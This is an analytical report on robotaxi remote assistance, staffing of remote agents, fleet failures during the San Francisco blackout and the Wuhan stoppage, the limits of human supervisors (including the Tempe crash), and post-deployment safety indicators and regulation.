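Tesla's letter describes the widest powers. Its staff can change the vehicle's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, when everything else has failed, drive it. They must start driving from a standstill, and the vehicle first checks the quality of the connection. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph (about 16 km/h), well above the speed in the Swiss tests. At that limit, the delay could be no more than about 0.32 seconds for the vehicle to travel no further than the same 1.4 metres before it responds. Tesla has not published its delay.

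Waymo states that it has never used remote driving. Its 2 mph tool comes close, because an agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it leaves a lane on a fast road. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, this is remote driving if the command goes straight to the wheels, and assistance if the ADS still plans the movement. It is unclear from Waymo's description which applies. Either way, delay poses little practical danger at 2 mph.

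None of these companies describes its remote staff as watching each vehicle continuously. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Zoox monitors its fleet, but its staff play no part in a vehicle's decisions until the ADS sends a request. Waymo's agents do not monitor vehicles between requests.

Only Waymo published enough to estimate a staffing ratio. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Not all of those vehicles are on the road at once, so there are fewer moving vehicles per agent. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That would be 64 vehicles per agent if Waymo still had 70 on duty, but it may well have hired more.

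Every company refused to tell Senator Markey how often its vehicles ask for help. Motional came closest to answering. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, but these are shares, so the total may not have fallen. Waymo reported that requests per mile have dropped materially, but treated the numbers as a trade secret. It also argued that a raw count would mislead because the automated driving system withdraws or resolves most requests itself. That is a fair objection to counting all requests, but Waymo could still publish the number that agents answer.

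Markey did not write to Baidu, which operates the Apollo Go robotaxis in China, so the letters contain no comparable figures for the company. Waymo claims in its letter that Chinese companies use remote driving, but Waymo is a competitor.

### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of agents a fleet keeps busy is

*agents = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request*

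If a thousand vehicles each request help once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, an average of 8.3 agents are busy at any time. If each vehicle requests help every five minutes, the average rises to 100.

A company also needs some spare staff, because requests bunch together by chance. Erlang C, the standard queueing formula, gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and answer times vary around an average of 30 seconds. For the first fleet, a vehicle waits an average of 34 seconds before anyone looks at its request if there are nine agents, and 1.4 seconds if there are 12. Certifying agents for different tasks reduces this benefit. If the company splits the 12 into two groups of six, each handling half the requests, the average wait rises to 5.4 seconds.

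These small margins are adequate only while the vehicles' problems are unrelated. Suppose 12 agents are on duty when something causes every vehicle to request help after each five minutes of driving and stand still until it gets an answer. The agents can answer 1,440 requests an hour, and each vehicle makes 12 requests per hour of driving, so the agents can keep only 120 vehicles moving. The other 880 stand still, and each waits about 37 minutes for an answer.

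Doubling the staff or halving the rate of requests would get another 120 vehicles moving. A software change can halve the rate much faster than a company can train people, which takes about 60 days at Motional.

The same arithmetic, applied to Waymo's disclosed numbers, gives only a maximum for how often its agents answer requests from vehicles. Seventy agents working without pause could give 8,400 half-minute answers an hour. Waymo's fleet was driving a combined total of about 24,000 miles each hour at the time, so the maximum is about one answer every three miles. The real frequency is probably much lower, because if agents were always busy, requests would wait in long queues even on an ordinary day.

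### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's electricity customers, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

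According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the company detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests to remote staff rose far above normal and responses slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

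Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per vehicle. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistook this for the number of stalled cars. Waymo notes that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest. Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted, although the commission had asked. Since each lasted at least two minutes, they add up to at least 53 hours.

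Cars that could handle dark traffic signals still blocked junctions because they were queuing for help from remote agents. Agents normally answered promptly, so waiting for them caused little disruption. Once requests arrived faster than agents could clear them, each new request lengthened the wait, and the cars had to stay where they were.

However, Waymo's figures don't fully explain the size of the backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings fell in the busiest hour and each produced a request, 29 agents could have kept up at 30 seconds per answer, fewer than half of the 70 Waymo reported on duty two months later. At two minutes per answer, the company would have needed 117. Agents must therefore have taken much longer than usual, or only some of them were available for these requests, or something else delayed the answers. The mobile network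 may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo's filing mentions only the volume of requests.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that people telephoning the company also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Having enough agents to answer its vehicles therefore doesn't ensure that a company will answer first responders quickly.

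Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline partly supports this, because Waymo kept accepting passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged. But the software also contributed. A car that left the junction before sending a request, or stopped sending requests when no answer came, would have blocked much less traffic.

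Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It told the city in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many staff it had added. The main remedy was therefore to let the cars proceed more often without confirmation from staff. This would reduce safety if the confirmations had been preventing mistakes at dark signals, and Waymo has not published how often agents told a car not to cross.

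Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that Waymo's San Francisco outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Two months earlier, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley and his coauthors had proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Such a simulation could have exposed the queue of assistance requests before the blackout did, if it sent requests from hundreds of cars at once.

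Waymo responded more quickly to the floods of 18 November 2026. It had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction, and water or some other fault disabled another. This was an easier test because a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

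### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and officials and company staff went to the vehicles. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number affected at 100 or more.

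Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours and could not reach customer service. The car displayed a message citing a "network issue". Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. Baidu suspended the service citywide, and China then stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

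The police reported a "system failure", and early reports gave no confirmed cause. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered the vehicles' safe-stop function. If communication did fail, extra remote staff would have helped little, because they too would have lost contact with the vehicles. In San Francisco, by contrast, nearly all the cars drove on once they had an answer or the traffic cleared. Planning for a queue of requests therefore doesn't prepare a company for a lost connection, which may require people who can travel to a hundred vehicles in one evening.

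### Losing the connection

With remote support, a vehicle's service depends on a mobile network that the company usually doesn't control. The Swiss project leaders list coverage gaps, limits on data volume and the lack of guaranteed network quality among the main obstacles to reliable remote operation. They recommend adjusting the video stream to the available capacity.

The American companies all claim that their vehicles remain safe without a connection. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the motorway if nobody answers a request. Motional stops a vehicle safely when the connection fails, partly so that staff do not lose track of the fleet.

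Markey's office takes such stops as evidence that the vehicles rely on timely human advice. The stops show that the service relies on the connection, but not that the ADS needs a human to avoid collisions, since a company may stop its vehicles because it could not help them if they needed it later. Pulling over is sensible when one vehicle loses its signal, but it can be dangerous when a network fails across a city. The same rule can then halt hundreds of vehicles within minutes, perhaps during an earthquake or a fire, and there may not be enough good places to park.

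Companies guard against some of these failures with duplicate control rooms. Waymo can move work among four sites, and Zoox can transfer requests to another centre or withdraw robotaxis from service if its staff are overloaded. A second control room does not help if the phone masts near the vehicles have lost power. A safer design would let a vehicle whose ADS still works continue to a proper parking place without remote advice and stop there.

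### Attacks through the remote link

A link that lets an employee influence a vehicle may also let an intruder do so. The harm an intruder could cause depends largely on which commands the vehicle accepts. Aurora argues that because its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, neither its own staff nor an attacker can drive one. This holds only if the software separating advice from control has no exploitable flaw, but accepting fewer commands still leaves an attacker much less to target. Tesla has to protect a more powerful remote function, and relies on hardware-based login checks, encryption and the limits on speed and starting conditions.

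An attacker who cannot steer the vehicles could still leave a fleet standing in the road, much as the blackout did, by blocking the connection or flooding the control room with false requests. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or forging messages, but it does not prevent jamming. The vehicles' ability to park without help is therefore also a defence against these attacks.

The Swiss project drew up 193 cybersecurity requirements for remote operation and checked 80 of them with penetration tests, in which testers tried to break into LOXO's vehicle and control station. Other requirements cover company procedures, which auditors can examine. In their letters, the American companies describe similar precautions, such as Zoox's private wireless network, but give no test results. Waymo reports that an independent audit of its remote assistance programme included cybersecurity.

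Staff with valid logins could also misuse their access. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that foreign laws may apply to them instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate foreign-based staff, partly on national security grounds. Waymo replies that it limits each agent to the tools they are certified to use, bans personal devices from the control room and keeps the most complex incidents for its American team. These controls limit what one dishonest employee could do in any country, but American authorities would still find it harder to inspect a control room in the Philippines or to prosecute someone who worked there.

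## Whether a person watching can prevent a crash

A remote assistant helps a vehicle that has detected its own difficulty. A real-time supervisor has the harder job of stopping a vehicle whose ADS has not recognised a danger. The supervisor must notice the danger, understand it, decide to intervene, and act while the vehicle keeps moving.

### How far the vehicle travels first

At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 13.9 metres every second. Suppose an alert person takes 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to brake after seeing a danger, and a remote connection adds 0.3 seconds for the video and the command together. A remote supervisor starts braking after 1.8 to 2.8 seconds, when the vehicle has travelled 25 to 39 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 16 metres, so the vehicle needs 41 to 55 metres to stop.

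The table shows what these figures imply when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. It does not include the fraction of a second that brakes need to reach full force.

| Who brakes | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS that detects the pedestrian | 0.1 s | 1 m | Stops more than 10 m short |
| Safety driver, quick | 1.5 s | 21 m | Hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h |
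| Safety driver, slow | 2.5 s | 35 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |
| Remote supervisor, quick | 1.8 s | 25 m | Hits the pedestrian at 42 km/h |
| Remote supervisor, slow | 2.8 s | 39 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

The quick safety driver does some good, because pedestrians are much more likely to survive an impact at 33 km/h than at 50. But only the ADS avoids the collision in the table's comparison.

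On-call staff get involved even later. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. After the collision, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

The response times in the table are for a person who is already looking at the right part of the road. A British government report, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, cites studies in which people needed 3 to 20 seconds to understand the traffic around them after a request to take over. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 42 to 278 metres in that time.

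A supervisor also has to recognise that the ADS is not going to respond. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian ahead brakes, but a supervisor expects the ADS to brake, as it nearly always does. Suppose the ADS normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², starting 32 metres before the pedestrian. If it has not started by then, the supervisor can still stop the vehicle in time by braking twice as hard, but must begin within the next 16 metres. That leaves 1.2 seconds to notice that the ADS has not braked and to press the pedal, which is less than the quickest response in the table. A supervisor who brakes earlier to be safe will mostly be overriding an ADS that was about to brake anyway.

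### Boredom, lost awareness and misplaced trust

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

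Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Drivers maintain it partly by driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people made their first relevant manoeuvre later when supervising automation than when driving, and had less time left before a collision. Most had responded to hazards proactively when they drove themselves.

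A person who trusts the automation too much can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

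A later analysis of those 76 drivers found that only people with high trust in the automation crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and requiring drivers to keep their hands there did not change how they responded. The drivers evidently saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. They had learned to expect this after half an hour without an error, and a good robotaxi can go for months without one.

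These were ordinary drivers using driver assistance. Professional safety drivers should do better because they have training, fixed shifts and a job to lose.

### Watching several vehicles from a control room

Remote supervision becomes much cheaper if one person can watch several vehicles. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) tested this arrangement with 24 people in a simulated control room. Each participant watched three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials, on a large screen divided into video feeds. The vehicles sometimes stopped, and the participant had to decide which needed help from a separate remote operator.

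Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. The study reports that they could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release about the same experiment, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), describes a considerable drop at nine. With only three vehicles, some participants called for help that the vehicles did not need.

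According to the press release, one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles, but the experiment tested a much easier task than preventing crashes. Participants looked for vehicles that had already stopped, and took 13 seconds on average to respond. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 181 metres in that time. Participants also had frequent events to keep them alert, because each vehicle produced a situation designed to prompt an intervention about every ten minutes, or about one every two minutes for someone watching five vehicles. The trials lasted fifteen minutes, which is too short to show much about attention at the end of a shift.

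A review by Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues, *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), questions remote supervision. Some companies propose to have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. The review argues that supervising from a distance is a fundamentally different task from supervising inside the vehicle, because delay and divided attention make the remote person less able to intervene in time. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that complacency after long inactivity slows a remote safety driver's reaction to a misbehaving vehicle. Similarly, Kröger and Brettin expect operators who rescue stranded cars to be more likely to make errors when sudden heavy demand follows a long idle period.

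### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

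| Seconds before impact | ADS | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
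| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The ADS discarded its record of the woman's movement every time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was walking into its path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also made it wait one second in an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. They counted on the safety driver to act during that second but gave the driver no signal when it began.

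The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had driven the route in automated mode 73 times before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. Given the response times above, an attentive driver would have had a good chance of stopping, but might not have managed it.

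The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed the company's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It described the lapse as a typical effect of automation complacency and said research consistently shows that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. People detect fewer failures when failures are rare, so they supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable. The driver's phone use made this an extreme case, but not a unique one. In less than a year of infrequent video checks, the company had caught 18 of its operators breaking its phone policy.

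Uber had also gone from two operators per vehicle to one about five months before the crash. After the crash, it went back to two and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures are sensible for a test programme, but they mean that reliably supervising one vehicle took two people and a machine to watch the driver.

Automatic braking might have done more than any of them. The Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the braking system's radar could interfere with the ADS's radar. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Relying on a human had let Uber test a vehicle with weaker emergency braking than the standard car.

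### When the human makes the mistake

A supervisor who can intervene can also intervene wrongly. In a mild example from Uber's records, a safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The driver may well have chosen the lesser harm. But a supervisor who brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, and one who steers suddenly can hit something the ADS would have avoided.

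*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) examined why participants called for help when a vehicle did not need it. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to act, whatever the reason for the stop. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants also intervened more often when an amber warning was removed from the screen, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected the removal to make people miss problems. They attribute the result to a bias towards action, since doing something feels more responsible than waiting.

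Participants also relied heavily on the vehicle to signal when it needed help. They helped 92% of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. This works well if the vehicle correctly detects when it needs help, but it gives little reason to expect that the same people would catch an error the vehicle had not detected.

A person can also lead a vehicle to abandon a correct decision. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped on the morning of 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms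 were still out, but nobody was hurt.

The ADS acted correctly until it received this answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave it. Texas law required the Waymo to stay where it was, although five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software was a weak point too. Austin's school district had reported other Waymos passing its buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles the month before to update their software.

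The assistant in Austin was answering a question, not supervising the vehicle in real time. But a remote supervisor would also have had to judge the scene through a screen, and the assistant misjudged it even though the vehicle was stationary and the question was direct. This single error doesn't show how often assistants are wrong.

### What safety drivers prevent in testing

Supervisors can still help. In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained safety driver at the wheel. Its vehicles had 18 contacts, including collisions and minor contacts. Waymo also simulated each safety driver takeover as if the driver had not intervened, and found another 29 contacts. By this count, the safety drivers prevented 29 of the 47 contacts, or 62%.

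The company ran the simulations itself, and they depend on assumptions about what other road users would have done. Most of the contacts were minor. Still, the result is evidence that people can supervise a good ADS. The drivers prevented one contact for every 210,000 miles, so a typical driver would have gone years without preventing one, yet they caught most of the errors that would have caused a contact. They probably stayed alert partly because they took over much more often in situations that would have ended harmlessly.

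### Why the benefit shrinks

The benefits and harms of supervision fit into a simple formula:

*crashes left = r × m + h*

Supervision reduces crashes only if *r* is greater than *h* / (1 − *m*), where *r* is the number of crashes per million miles without a supervisor, *m* is the share of those crashes that the supervisor fails to prevent, and *h* is the number of crashes per million miles that the supervisor causes by intervening wrongly.

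Suppose that a supervisor misses half of the crashes, so *m* is 0.5, and intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 miles, with one in 10,000 of these interventions causing a crash, so *h* is 0.1. Both values are illustrative. For realistic starting rates, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The last column shows how long someone would have to watch one vehicle, at an average of 30 km/h, to reduce the number of crashes by one.

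| ADS | Crashes per million miles without a supervisor | With a supervisor | Net reduction | Hours of watching per crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 100 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 1,100 |
| As safe as human drivers | 4.06 | 2.13 | 1.93 | 28,000 |
| As safe as Waymo | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 99,000 |
| Safer still | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | No benefit |

A supervisor of the prototype prevents about one crash in every six months of full-time work. At Waymo's rate, preventing one takes about 50 years, so most supervisors would retire without having done so. The supervisor's skill is the same in every row, so the benefit falls only because there are fewer crashes to prevent.

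In practice, the supervisor would probably also miss a larger share of crashes as the ADS improved, partly because their attention would decline and partly because the ADS would first eliminate its own mistakes, leaving the crashes that other drivers cause. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, and 25 of those were collisions from behind, which a supervisor can rarely prevent. If the supervisor missed 90% of crashes at Waymo's crash rate, supervision would reduce crashes only from 1.28 to 1.25 per million miles. If they missed 95%, supervision would increase crashes to 1.32 per million miles.

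The formula counts every crash equally, so it may undervalue a supervisor who mainly prevents serious ones. Nobody has measured *h* for a deployed fleet, so the point at which supervision starts to do harm could be well above or below these figures. *r* can also jump if a faulty update makes a mature ADS as dangerous as a prototype. Supervisors would then be valuable again until the company withdrew the update. The case for safety drivers is therefore much stronger in the first weeks of a new version than after millions of uneventful miles.

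### Tesla's cars with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service seems to offer a natural experiment, because the company first put a person in every car and later ran some cars without one. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). By July 2026, Tesla was claiming more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026).

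That distance is too short to support a firm conclusion. By the rule of three, no incidents in 380,000 miles is consistent with a rate of up to 7.9 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its own cities is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a human driver would have about a 24% chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash. It is also unclear which crashes Tesla counted as "notable".

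Later reports are less favorable but no easier to interpret. Tesla's Cybercab, a different model, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical investment newsletter, calculates from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have grown faster than its miles, and counts five interventions by remote operators. Remote operators may also contribute to crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash report that classifies the incident as a remote operator collision.

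A fair comparison would need crash counts and mileage for cars with and without monitors, on the same streets, at the same hours and with the same software. Tesla has not published these figures. Even with them, the comparison would be skewed if Tesla had removed its monitors first where it trusted the software most.

### Dangers that develop slowly

A supervisor has a much better chance when the danger takes several seconds to develop. Suppose the robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one enters it at 30 km/h, 40 metres before the trench. It can stop within six metres, so braking must begin within 4.1 seconds. A remote supervisor who is watching and needs 1.8 to 2.8 seconds to apply the brakes can stop it in time.

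The odds of preventing a crash fall if the supervisor is watching five vehicles. A supervisor who looks at each screen for two seconds in turn takes ten seconds to check all five. To prevent the crash, the supervisor must look at the right screen within 1.3 to 2.3 seconds of the mistake, and the chance of doing so is only 33% to 43%. An alarm could draw attention to the right screen, but in this example the ADS does not detect that anything is wrong.

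Watching several vehicles matters less when the remote supervisor has more warning. If a flooded stretch of road is visible from 150 metres away, the supervisor of a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h has about seven seconds to look at the right screen before it is too late to brake. A supervisor making the same round of five screens will look at the right one in time about nine times in ten. The supervisor still has to recognise that the water is dangerous and realise that the ADS has not done so.

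Some slow dangers do not need a person watching. The Waymo that stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge stood there for more than two minutes before the crash behind it. A computer that tracks the vehicle's speed and position can detect a stop in a freeway lane at once and alert someone to deal with it. The flooded road is harder to detect this way. If the ADS classifies the water as wet tarmac, the vehicle's speed and position look normal until it drives in, and only a person watching the camera images, or a separate system that checks them, could stop it.

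## Checking safety after deployment without watching each vehicle

A company can look for faults across its whole fleet instead of having someone watch each vehicle. The company records what the vehicles do, compares these records with the claims in the safety case, and restricts or repairs the fleet when a claim proves false. Regulators call this in-service monitoring. It can find errors that validation missed, but it takes hours or months, so it can't stop a vehicle that is about to crash.

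### From a logged event to a corrected fleet

Suppose a safety case claims that the ADS wrongly enters no more than one in 10,000 closed lanes, and the fleet encounters 2,000 closed lanes a week. The company logs each wrong entry and divides the total by the number of closed lanes encountered. The result is a safety performance indicator, a measurement used to test whether a claim still holds. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes such indicators as a way to check the assumptions behind a safety case.

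Next, the company needs a threshold for how many wrong entries in a week trigger an alarm. If the claim is true, the fleet makes 0.2 wrong entries a week on average, so a threshold of two would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the true rate is one in 500, the fleet makes four a week on average and has a 91% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week.

Once the threshold is reached, engineers replay the recordings to find out whether the sensors missed the cones or the planning software gave them too little weight. Meanwhile, the company can keep its vehicles away from roadworks. The engineers then test a correction, release it to a few vehicles and revise the safety case. If an authority approved the original vehicle, the company may need that authority's agreement before lifting the restriction.

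The first step is the weakest, because an ADS that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not log an error. The company needs other sources, such as lists of planned roadworks, later analysis of the camera recordings, or reports from police and the public. Texans can now file complaints about automated vehicles on a state website, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A company that counted only crashes would have missed the fault that led Waymo to recall its cars for passing stopped school buses. At the time of the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

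### Leading and lagging indicators

TRL, a British transport research organisation, argues that a regulator needs both lagging and leading indicators because traffic safety statistics alone are not sufficient. Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while leading indicators measure events that tend to precede harm, such as near misses.

Leading indicators such as near misses can reveal a problem much sooner than injury crashes can. At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's fleet would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update raised the rate by half, the average would rise to four, but 28% of weeks would have four or more even without the update. If near misses are 50 times as common as injury crashes, the same 50% increase would raise them from about 134 to 201 a week, which would almost never happen by chance.

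Tracking near misses to check safety works only if they rise and fall with crashes. An update that makes a vehicle more cautious might cause more hard braking and fewer collisions, so a company that counted hard braking as a sign of near misses would wrongly conclude that the vehicle had become more dangerous.

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a test in 2026 of two candidate indicators, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead) and time-to-collision (that gap divided by the closing speed). The data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people driving their own cars, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Headway scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time-to-collision scored 0.832.

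These scores are areas under a curve that plots the share of crashes an indicator flags against the share of normal driving it wrongly flags, at every threshold. If someone picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the crash has the more dangerous headway 88.3% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Headway may have done better because a car following five metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time-to-collision, even though it has almost no room if the car ahead brakes.

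If the headway measurements for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.883 means that one possible threshold flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, that threshold produces about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it flags. That is too many for a control room to use it to decide which vehicle to watch. It is more useful for a whole fleet, because a company can check whether vehicles cross the threshold more or less often after an update.

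The test also involved human drivers, and an ADS may keep different distances for good reasons. The gap shrinks to zero in any rear-end collision, so a high score is evidence of prediction only if the measurement ends well before the impact. Neither indicator would detect a vehicle driving into floodwater or into an empty closed lane.

A company needs different indicators for different dangers. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity in automated-vehicle crashes, recommends monitoring scenarios instead of adding up events. Repeated low-speed contacts in tight spaces raise a different concern from repeated conflicts with moving road users, and crashes on faster roads may deserve their own review even if rare.

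### What companies must report

UN Regulation No. 185, which also governs validation, requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously after deployment and report on it, according to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. These duties are not yet in force. A proposal for the official guidance would refer manufacturers to industry documents on choosing safety performance indicators, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and leading indicators are on the agenda for the next round of amendments.

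The wording of the guidance will determine what authorities learn. In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a drafting group proposed text on failures to reach a safe stop, covering cases where an ADS does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The group removed provisions about the choice of stopping place and postponed deciding how to treat stops that contribute to a collision. If a safety case allows a vehicle to stop in a freeway lane, a manufacturer could conclude that such a stop was not a failure.

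Britain plans to give a regulator continuing powers over approved vehicles under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) says the regulator would check whether vehicles still pass. It could fine the responsible company, order it to comply, or change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The government would also publish an annual assessment of how self-driving vehicles perform.

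Separate inspectors would investigate incidents without assigning blame, as aviation investigators do. Companies have more reason to be candid with investigators who are not seeking to fine them. Because some might still hide evidence, the Act also allows prosecution for misleading regulators about safety.

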